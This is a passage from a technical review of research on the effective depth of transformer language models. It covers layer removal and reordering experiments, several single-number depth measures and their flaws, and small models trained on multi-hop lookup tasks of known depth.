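Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without fine-tuning. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was nearly as bad in some. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, as expected from the table if layers contribute mostly independently. Belrose and colleagues had earlier applied the deletion test used on image networks to a transformer and found that only the first layer was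 crucial.

The models that show the same broad pattern differ in how many dependent steps they allow. Each Pythia layer allows one step instead of GPT-2's two, because its attention and MLP sublayers read the same input and run in parallel.

These tests change so little that they could leave a long chain of dependent steps mostly intact. Swapping two adjacent layers in a 32-layer model changes the order of only that pair. Lad and colleagues also caution that their results are averages and that individual tokens may take different routes through the network.

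### Changing many layers at once

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, changed long stretches of layers in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the resulting perplexity (lower is better) and the number of layers that must still run in sequence.

| Change | Layers affected | Perplexity | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 | 32 |
| Run in random order | 15 to 25 | 9.1 | 32 |
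| Run all at once | 17 to 27 | 9.3 | 23 |
| Run in neighboring pairs | 4 to 29 | 9.1 | 19 |

Running 26 layers in parallel pairs did about as much damage as running a much shorter stretch all at once. This suggests that layers depend less on their immediate neighbors than on the combined output of layers further back. Pairing preserves most of this dependence, since each pair still receives the output of every earlier pair, so the result doesn't show that all 26 layers work in parallel. The rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 is also not negligible, since it means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token fell by about a third.

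To make the model faster, Calvo González and colleagues ran the paired layers on two processors. This version adds up the attention outputs of both layers before either MLP reads them. The second layer's MLP can therefore still use the first layer's attention output, so the pair loses less than the full term above. Across their tests, the method produced about 1.2 times as many tokens per second and kept 95% to 99% of the original accuracy. More pairing brought a sudden decline on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

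| Llama 2 7B, layers in sequence | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (normal) | 45.8% | 78.2% |
| 25 | 45.3% | 76.7% |
| 24 | 40.8% | 75.8% |
| 23 | 35.2% | 73.7% |

Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, declined more gradually. If an answer stays the same after pairing, the modified network can reach it with the remaining number of sequential layers. The original network might still use a longer chain.

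Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compared more ways of rearranging the middle layers of Llama 2 7B. Skipping the layers did the most harm, followed by running them in parallel, reversing their order and randomizing their order. On average, a random order keeps half of all pairs of layers in their original sequence, while reversing keeps none, so the smaller harm from random order suggests that the layers depend on one another to some extent.

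Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was by far the most harmful change. The layers must therefore do different things, even if many of them don't need one another's results. Skipping or reordering layers mainly tests whether they depend on one another, rather than whether they do similar things.

Sun and colleagues also found that running the layers in parallel several times, with each round reading the previous round's output, worked much better than running them once. The best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of layers. This could mean that the layers need several rounds of dependent computation, but the way the experiment combined their outputs offers a simpler explanation. Sun and colleagues *averaged* the outputs of the parallel layers. If each output includes the stream that the layer received, as is usual, the result for $M$ layers is

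$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

Averaging the contributions of ten layers applies only a tenth of their total update per round, so it would take about ten rounds to reach the update's normal size. Calvo González and colleagues avoid this by adding the contributions instead.

### Removing almost half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions at the last token. They then repaired ("healed") the shortened model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

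Llama 2 70B kept most of its MMLU accuracy until 40% to 50% of its 80 layers had been removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Accuracy collapsed at about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that among eight models, those with a lower measured depth relative to their number of layers could lose more layers, but treats this as suggestive.

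MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and many of its questions may need little composition. The flat part of the curve shows that roughly half the layers are enough for such questions. It is therefore better evidence of the depth the benchmark requires than of the depth the full model uses. A model could still do well on MMLU after losing its ability to chain facts.

Healing makes it even harder to draw conclusions about the original model. When Gromov and colleagues chose which block to remove by similarity, healing made only a modest difference to MMLU accuracy. When they instead removed the deepest layers except the last, accuracy collapsed quickly without healing, but with healing it nearly matched that of the similarity method. The same layers can thus look essential or dispensable, depending on whether the model was healed. Similarly, Calvo González and colleagues paired layers in Llama 3.2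 3B until its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.1% to 46.9%, then raised it to 53.0% by fine-tuning the paired layers. A healed model shows what a shallower network can learn to do from the original's weights, but it may compute differently from the original.

If a model fails after layers are skipped without healing, the cause is ambiguous. The later layers may lack a result they need, or they may fail only because their input is unfamiliar. A model that still works is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the layers are independent. Self-repair may have preserved the answer, which requires a later layer to depend on earlier ones. The pairwise score would detect this dependence, but an accuracy test would not.

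### Mathematics and written answers

Mathematics is much more sensitive to these changes. Gromov and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers from Llama 2 70B. When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, GSM8K was the only benchmark that did not decline gradually. This may be because calculations require more dependent steps than factual questions do, but HellaSwag accuracy also fell immediately in Gromov and colleagues' test, and choosing a plausible continuation doesn't obviously require many.

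Song, Wang and colleagues showed in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) that how important a layer appears also depends on how the model is scored. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also hurt performance. In the worst cases, removing a single layer of Qwen3 8B, such as layer 6, 23 or 35, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 percentage points.

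Such a drop can occur without a long chain in any single forward pass, because a written solution takes many passes and one wrong token can spoil it. If removing a layer caused a serious error at 1% of tokens, a 200-token solution would contain at least one such error 87% of the time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B stayed robust on MMLU even when it wrote out its reasoning first.

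Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3 8B, so no later layer in the same pass can use its output. Its importance for GSM8K must therefore come from its direct effect on the predicted token. A layer can thus be indispensable for a reasoning benchmark without supplying an intermediate result to later layers.

Csordás and colleagues used GSM8K for their pairwise tests because earlier work had found mathematics to be the most sensitive to such changes. Even on GSM8K, layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B depended little on each other. Mathematics can be sensitive to missing layers even when late layers are weakly connected, if each late layer makes a small, separate contribution that a precise answer needs.

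### Loss and the number of layers

If many layers contribute in parallel, adding more of them should still improve predictions, in the way that averaging more measurements reduces error. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for this pattern in the loss of language models, which measures their error in predicting the next token. They fitted the formula

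$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{\ell^{\,p}} + \frac{b}{m^{\,q}} + \frac{c}{D^{\,r}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, $\ell$ the number of layers, $m$ the width of the model and $D$ the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that the fit determines, and $p$ is the depth exponent. About 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained to study the effects of scale, gave $p = 1.2 \pm 0.3$. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\ell$, so doubling the number of layers halves that part and leaves the others unchanged.

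Averaging would produce this relationship. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, derive it for a small attention model whose prediction is the average of its layers' predictions. If $A$ is the layers' average squared error and $C$ is the average product of the errors of two different layers, the loss with $L$ layers is

$$\mathcal{R}_L = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

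If $A$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.28 with 10 layers, 0.24 with 20 and 0.22 with 40. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between layers but not the error they share, so the loss approaches 0.2.

Peng and colleagues trained such models to find the two tokens most similar to a query and average the values attached to them. The loss above its floor fell approximately as $1/L$. Every layer in these models reads the same fixed context, so the layers are parallel by design. The experiment shows that parallel layers can produce this relationship, but not that the layers of a language model are parallel.

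Liu and colleagues consider two other explanations for language models. If each layer added a new level of abstraction, the residual stream should stop changing early for easy tokens and keep changing in deeper layers for hard ones. In Pythia 410M, however, the middle layers turned the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the rest were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models, the average angle per layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

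Alternatively, the layers might compute serially, following a smooth path in small steps that each start where the last one ended. But successive updates in Pythia pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path. Liu and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a deeper one that followed such a path, and the depth exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. It was close to 1 early in training, though, so the argument against smooth paths assumes that large language models have trained for long enough.

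Even if layers reduce error by averaging, they need not work in parallel. A running average gives the same result as averaging all the measurements at once, but each update uses the previous average. The two procedures have the same error but different numbers of dependent steps, so we can't tell from the loss curve alone which one the layers use.

The loss also averages over ordinary text, where long chains may be rare. If one token in a thousand requires a deep computation, and extra layers reduce the loss on that token from 4 to 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. The fitted formula has an average error of 0.4%, or 0.01 for a loss of 2.5, which is too large to detect such an improvement.

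Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker form of composition fits their results. Layers may form groups with different functions, where the layers within a group average out one another's errors and each group builds on the one before. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia 12B should complete with "Seattle". When they corrupted the name and then restored single activations, they found one group of layers that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracts the city. An 80-layer model with four groups of 20 layers might perform only four main steps in sequence, and a 160-layer model might perform the same four with 40 layers each.

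Csordás and colleagues found a similar correspondence between models of different depths. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as expected if the larger model spread the same sequence of stages over more layers. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a computation the deeper model performs on only a few tokens would hardly affect the average match.

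## Single-number measures of effective depth

Skipping one layer at a time gives a separate score for every pair of layers. To compare models or tasks, researchers often condense measurements like these into one number. Several papers call their number effective depth, but they define it differently, so values from different papers can't be compared directly.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues summarize their layer-skipping tests with a depth score:

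$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_{m} e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$. One version defines it as how much skipping the layer affects later tokens, averaged over the later layers. Another defines it as how much skipping the layer changes the predicted probabilities at those tokens. The score is the average layer index, weighted by importance, so it rises when later layers matter more.

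They calculated the score for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops and for competition problems of different difficulty levels from the MATH dataset, with 20 random examples per level. If models used later layers for longer chains, the score should have risen. It stayed flat in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in the Qwen 3 models.

A flat score doesn't show that the chains stayed the same length. Consider two networks with four layers. In the chain, each layer uses only the output of the layer before. In the parallel network, each layer reads the input and supplies a quarter of the evidence for the answer. If importance is the share of the evidence that disappears when a layer is skipped, the two networks get the same score:

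| | Importance of layers 1 to 4 | Depth score | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | 4 |
| Parallel layers | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 / 1 = 2.5 | 1 |

Measuring a layer's importance by its effect on later layers instead doesn't solve the problem. If the layers were perfectly independent, every importance would be zero and the score would be undefined. But in a real network, normalization makes every layer depend slightly on everything before it. Suppose skipping a layer changes each later layer by 1 in the chain and by 0.02 in the parallel network. The top layer has no later layers to affect, so the importances are 1, 1, 1 and 0 in the chain, and 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0 in the parallel network. Both networks score 2, because dividing by the total importance removes the difference in strength.

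The score also does not reflect how widely the important layers are spread. Three equally important steps at layers 19 to 21 have an average index of 20, and so do 21 equally important steps at layers 10 to 30. In the models that Curth and colleagues fine-tuned on family stories, longer stories made the mixing of information start earlier and end later. Such a change could make a chain considerably longer without changing the depth score.

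### How much each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues also measure the size and direction of what each layer adds to the residual stream:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l \rVert_2} \qquad\qquad c_l = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert_2\,\lVert h_l \rVert_2}$$

The relative contribution $r_l$ compares the length of the addition with the length of the stream. The cosine similarity $c_l$ is close to 0 if the layer writes in a new direction, positive if it strengthens what is already there, and negative if it erases some of it.

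In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contribution is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and grows again in the last few layers. The cosine similarity starts near zero, becomes mostly positive, then mostly negative, and turns positive again at the middle of the network. Both changes near the middle fit the conclusion from the skipping tests that the second half mostly refines the prediction. Qwen 3 32B is an exception, since its early layers contribute less than its late ones.

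Part of the decline occurs because each layer in a residual network adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The stream then has length 2 after four layers and length 8 after 64, so the next layer's relative contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.125, even though every layer adds the same amount. A model could compensate by learning larger weights in later layers, but most training procedures penalize large weights.

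In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues trace the weakness of deep layers to the standard practice of normalizing the input to each sublayer. This lets the variance of the residual stream grow exponentially with depth, until deep layers mostly pass on their input. Scaling down the normalized values in deeper layers made those layers contribute more and improved pretraining in models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Small contributions in the upper layers may therefore reflect the network's design rather than what its tasks require. However, steady growth of the stream would make contributions decline gradually, so it doesn't explain their sharp drop in the middle of Llama.

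The cosine similarity can be high even when a layer adds a new result. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (3, 1), the similarity is 0.95, which looks like almost pure strengthening. But the 1 in the second coordinate could be an intermediate result that a later layer needs. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Small changes that matter

Studies that remove layers often rank them by a related score, one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream scores near zero and counts as dispensable. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared this score with the drop in accuracy from removing each layer. They tested the 28 middle layers of a Pythia, a Mistral and an OLMo model on ten datasets.

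The score was a poor predictor of how much removing a layer would change accuracy. Its correlation with that change was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where a perfect predictor would reach −1. It gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, only slightly better than the 96.4% expected from a random ranking of 28 layers. Even ignoring small errors, it was wrong in 53.6% of cases. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, yet removing it reduced the model's accuracy by 66% on average.

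Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that for any set of labeled inputs, there is a transformer that classifies all of them correctly but gets every one wrong without its lowest-scoring layer, even though that layer's score can be arbitrarily close to zero. In their construction, the layer makes a small change that later layers amplify. For example, if the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the layer's score is only about 0.00005. But if a later layer multiplies that component by 1,000, it can determine the answer. A count of dependent steps should include this connection, because the later layer depends on the earlier one.

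The choice of score also affects conclusions about tasks. Roughly the same layers look unimportant on every dataset when scored by cosine similarity, but removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of coding tasks. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead removed the layers of Llama 3 8B that mattered least for accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions, accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. Accuracy is a better measure of whether a model needs a layer, but no deletion test shows whether other layers use that layer's output.

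### Three transition points in one model

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define effective depth as the layer where a model switches from computing to refining. They locate this layer in three ways:

- **Cosine similarity.** The layer where the similarity between the additions and the stream, averaged over whole layers, attention sublayers and MLPs, turns from negative to positive.
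- **Divergence.** The layer where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, a measure of how much the two differ, falls below half of its maximum.
- **Overlap.** The first layer where the logit lens's top five tokens share more than 30% of their members with the model's final top five, on average.

They applied these definitions to Qwen 2.5 models and to versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. The table gives the number of layers up to and including the transition in the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B. The number after the slash is for the long-reasoning version. AIME 2024 is a mathematics contest for high-school students.

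| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 44 / 43 | 47 / 43 | 47 / 47 |
| Divergence | 61 / 59 | 58 / 56 | 60 / 58 |
| Overlap | 62 / 62 | 60 / 59 | 61 / 59 |

On HellaSwag, the base model has 20 layers left after the transition when measured by cosine similarity, but only two when measured by overlap. Changing the definition can move the result by 18 layers, while changing the task or the model moves it by at most four. The gap may arise partly because the logit lens often decodes middle layers poorly, which would make the divergence and overlap transitions appear late.

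Hu and colleagues conclude that training for long reasoning doesn't increase effective depth, and that models don't use more layers for harder tasks. They attribute the better reasoning of the DeepSeek versions to their longer text, which gives a model more forward passes. Their results give some support to the claim about harder tasks. By cosine similarity, the transition came later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models and earlier in two, which might reflect the difference between mathematical and ordinary text. The transition was no later overall on the much harder AIME problems, where it came later than on GSM8K in three models and earlier in four.

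But a harder contest problem may only require a longer solution, not more dependent steps in any single forward pass. Curth and colleagues' objection to averaging over many answer tokens also applies here. Under more controlled conditions, the cosine measure can vary with chain length. After Curth and colleagues fine-tuned models on family stories, almost all of the models showed markedly lower cosine similarity for stories with more hops.

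Hu and colleagues also report that effective depth is a stable fraction of total depth in models of different sizes. By cosine similarity on HellaSwag, it was 61%, 61%, 58% and 69% in base models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But by divergence, it rose from 75% in the smallest to 95% in the largest. The divergence rule can also fail, as when it placed the transition on GSM8K at layer 1 in the smallest long-reasoning model, compared with layer 22 in the base model. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

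### Tokens whose prediction settles late

A single transition point per model can't show differences between tokens. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, calculate a settling layer for each token that a model writes. They compare the logit lens's probabilities at layer $l$ with the final ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{t,l}$, which is zero if the two are identical. For a text of $T$ tokens, the settling layer $c_t$ and the deep-thinking ratio are

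$$c_t = \min\{\,l : D_{t,l} \leq g\,\} \qquad\qquad \text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[c_t \geq \lceil \rho L \rceil\big]$$

The ratio is the share of tokens that settle in the top part of the network. Chen and colleagues set $g = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$, so in a 36-layer model a token counts if it settles in the last six layers. A higher $g$ makes tokens settle earlier and lowers the ratio. The term "settle" is slightly misleading, because a prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10 still has a settling layer of 10 if it then moves away until layer 35.

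In GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, common words such as "and" often settled early, while tokens after an operator such as "+" or "=" settled late. Chen and colleagues sorted responses to mathematics and science questions into five groups by ratio and correlated each group's ratio with its accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98.

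A higher ratio doesn't mean the model did more serial work overall. When GPT-OSS 120B ran at a higher reasoning setting, with the same weights, its ratio fell and its accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model does less work per token at that setting but writes more tokens. In one example, a wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while a right answer to the same question had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 late-settling tokens, more than five times as many as the right one. Late settling at a token also doesn't imply a long chain of dependent steps there, and the same is true of the prediction depth of Belrose and colleagues.

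### Effective depth as similarity between layers

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* uses the term for a measure of how similar the residual stream is at different layers. The researchers ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each of 16 models and averaged the stream over the tokens of each passage. They compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). It is 1 if two layers arrange the passages in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. If $s_{ij}$ is the CKA of layers $i$ and $j$, then

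$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}}$$

One measure of effective depth is 1 divided by the average CKA over all $L^2$ ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It equals $L$ if all the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. Statisticians use the same formula in another form to calculate how many independent measurements a series of correlated ones is equivalent to.

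The scale is misleading for residual networks. Suppose each layer adds an equally large update that is unrelated to all the others, which is as much variety as the layers could provide. After layer $i$, the stream is the sum of $i$ updates. After a later layer $j$, it still contains those $i$ updates among its $j$, and the CKA of the two layers is $i/j$. With four layers, the six pairs have similarities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/3, 2/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3. Each pair counts twice and each layer matches itself perfectly, so the total is 10 over 16 ordered pairs. The average is 0.625 and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.6. For $L$ layers, the same calculation gives

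$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is less than 2 at any depth. Among the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which have 32 to 64 layers, the measured values range from 1.15 to 2.30. That doesn't mean they use only one or two layers, because a network in which every layer added something entirely new would also score just under 2.

| Model | Layers | $D_{\text{eff}}$ | With unrelated updates | With random weights |
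|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | – |

The last column shows that the number depends little on what a model has learned. Networks with random weights, which can't answer any questions, score about as high as trained ones. Gemma's high value comes from a few very long vectors at the start of each text. When the researchers scaled all token vectors to the same length before averaging, Gemma's value fell to about 1.3.

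Fifteen of the 16 models score 21% to 44% below the value for unrelated updates. Based on further calculations in the same study, most of this gap comes from similarities between the updates of different layers. CKA ignores rotation, so two layers can write in different directions and still count as similar if their updates arrange the passages in the same way relative to one another.

A higher $D_{\text{eff}}$ isn't necessarily better. The researchers trained small 12-layer networks on Shakespeare and shrank the residual stream by a fixed factor at every sublayer before adding the new output. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size each time raised $D_{\text{eff}}$ from about 1.1 to 3.2, but those networks never did better than predicting characters by their overall frequency.

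### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

The linear maps between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, mentioned in the previous section, compare depth across models instead of within one. The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger 48, which makes 1,344 pairs. For each pair, Csordás and colleagues measured the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14\text{B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5\text{B}}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14\text{B}} \rVert_2}$$

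where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the smaller model to layer $l$ of the larger. If the larger model used its 20 extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Instead, the lowest errors formed a diagonal, so that layer 7 of the smaller model, for example, would correspond roughly to layer 12 of the larger.

If the larger model only stretches the same computation over more layers, its used depth could be the same as the smaller model's or greater. Suppose the smaller model retrieves a fact in four layers and the larger model in seven. The seven layers may amount to one dependent step if each adds part of the fact independently, but they form a longer chain than the four did if each corrects the previous layer's result. The maps would show the same diagonal in both cases.

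### Location, convergence and redundancy

| Measure | Property it tracks |
|---|---|
| Depth score | Average location of the layers that affect later tokens |
| Sign change of the cosine similarity | Location where layers begin to strengthen what is already in the stream |
| Divergence and overlap transitions | Convergence of the prediction, averaged over tokens |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Share of tokens whose prediction converges late |
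| $D_{\text{eff}}$ | Redundancy between the states at different layers |

The toy networks from the first section show why most of these measures can't count dependent steps. On any input $x$, the serial and parallel versions both write $2x$ into the second slot and $4x$ into the third, so their residual streams are identical in every normal run. Cosine similarity, the logit lens, $D_{\text{eff}}$ and the linear maps use only these streams, so they must give the same result for both networks.

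The depth score differs in using interventions, but it can rank the two networks in the wrong order. On input 3, both output 18. Skipping layer 1 changes the serial network's output by 18 and the parallel network's by 6, while skipping layer 2 changes either output by 12. If these changes are used as the layers' importances, the serial network scores (1 × 18 + 2 × 12) / 30 = 1.4 and the parallel network scores (1 × 6 + 2 × 12) / 18 = 1.67. The parallel network has fewer dependent steps but gets the higher score, because a smaller share of its total importance lies in layer 1.

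## Tests on models trained for tasks of known depth

Researchers can use a toy network to detect a bad measure because they can read the network's structure from its arithmetic. They can't do this for Llama 3.1 70B, so if one method finds a chain of five steps in it and another finds twelve, there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial tasks whose dependencies they choose, and check whether their measurements find those dependencies inside the model.

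### What the experimenter has to control

Even when a task defines a sequence of dependent steps, a model may reach the answer another way. The test questions must be new, so that the model can't have memorized the combined facts. The facts must be random, so that nothing about the first entity hints at the answer. The experimenter also has to work out which algorithms could solve the task and what the chosen measurement would show for each, because a task with an obvious step-by-step solution may have a shorter one.

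It is easy to overestimate how many sequential steps a task needs. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) give a model the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and ask which node lies a given number of hops after a starting node. Fifteen hops forward lead to the same node as one hop backward, so no question needs more than eight sequential steps.

Random facts can create shortcuts too. Suppose each of ten relations maps each of 200 entities to a randomly chosen entity. Because some entities share a result, a chain of ten lookups leads from 200 starting points to only about 30 different answers, which makes guessing much easier. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, avoid such shortcuts with a permutation constraint, which requires that no two entities have the same result for a given relation.

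### Up to four lookups in a 12-layer model

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Their larger dataset has 500 people in five tiers of 100, and each of 20 relations links a person to a random person in the next tier. The training text contained every fact and some of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used other questions, on which a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

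The models learned to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions almost perfectly, but longer chains required far more training questions. On the larger dataset, two hops took 20,000 questions, three hops took 200,000, and four hops took 2 million, an eighth of all possible four-hop questions. With 1 million, four-hop accuracy was 6.3%. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Longer chains therefore needed more training questions mostly because of the number of ways to combine relations.

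Longer chains also required more layers. On a smaller dataset, where guessing gives 2%, they trained models of different depths with as many questions as the 12-layer model had needed:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each additional hop raises the number of layers needed to exceed 90% by one, from three to four to five. A model that did one lookup per layer would show this increase, but a shallower model that fails after a fixed amount of training might succeed if trained longer.

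Interventions on the 12-layer model give more direct evidence of a chain. Linear probes found all four entities at the last token before the answer, and hardly anywhere else. Yao and colleagues then paired questions whose chains differ at a single hop, such as Robert to William to Emma to Adam and Lisa to William to Emma to Adam. Copying the last token's vector from the second question into the first at an early layer replaces Robert with Lisa. The model then applies the first question's next relation to Lisa, which usually leads to the wrong person. Once the model has looked up William, both runs hold the same entity, and copying the vector no longer causes errors. The layer at which the errors stop therefore shows when that lookup is complete.

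Changing the first entity affected the answer most in layer 1 and very little in deeper layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in still deeper layers. This establishes that the lookups happen in order and that each depends on the one before it, since the answer went wrong only while the next lookup still needed the altered entity.

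Two results fit a model that fetches each relation when it needs it, rather than combining relations in advance. When the researchers replaced MLP outputs at the relation tokens, only those in the first layer mattered, and the last token seemed not to read the fourth relation until about layer 4. Combining relations would have taken fewer steps. The relations come before the name in these questions, so the model could have treated "the teacher of the instructor of" as one lookup and covered four hops with two such lookups.

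Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers must grow linearly with the number of hops $k$:

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the length of the residual stream vector and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the starting entity. The bound is far too weak to explain the table. With 16-bit values, a vector of 768 numbers and 12 heads, it requires only one layer for every 1.18 million hops, so the evidence for roughly one layer per hop comes from the experiments.

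### Facts stored too low in the network

A second hop may fail, as Biran and colleagues proposed, because the remaining layers don't store the fact it needs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* isolates this problem in an eight-layer transformer. The training data stated every fact singly, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. This gives four kinds of new question:

| First fact appeared in two-hop training questions | Second fact did | Model can answer |
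|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Partly, after longer training |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No |

With the logit lens, the change from the first hop to the second appears at layer 5. By that layer, the bridge entity has a high probability at the token for the first relation. Above layer 5, the prediction at the token for the second relation changes from that same token to the answer.

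For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 predicts the final state almost perfectly for single facts, but does noticeably worse for two-hop questions. The upper layers therefore learn to look up a fact only if training questions require it as a second hop. Success also depends on a consistent representation of the bridge entity. Early in training, replacing the entity's vector at layer 5 with the vector for the same entity reached through a different fact usually made the answer wrong. This stopped at about the time the model began to answer new questions.

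The failures disappeared when the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so that any fact available for the first hop was also available for the second. Kohli and colleagues found the same contrast between a four-layer block run twice and an ordinary eight-layer model. Both apply eight layers in sequence, but only the looped model learned to combine facts that had never appeared in two-hop training questions. The ordinary model failed however long it trained, even though the logit lens could find the right bridge entity. The layer where the bridge entity first becomes decodable can therefore look normal even in a model that never carries out the second hop.

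### Rearrangements that models combine in pairs

The four-hop model has to look up one fact after another, but a model that tracks rearrangements of objects can combine them in pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas worked out in advance what each method would look like to a probe. Let $a_t$ be the rearrangement at position $t$, and $s_t$ the combined effect of all rearrangements so far. A step-by-step method computes

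$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,a_t$$

and completes one more position per layer. An associative scan, which combines neighboring groups, computes

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is what position $t$ holds after layer $l$. The first factor covers an earlier group of rearrangements and the second the group just after it, so each layer doubles the number that a position has combined. For a sequence of 100, a probe should find the correct order of the objects at these shares of positions:

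| After layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Associative scan | 2% | 8% | 32% | 100% |

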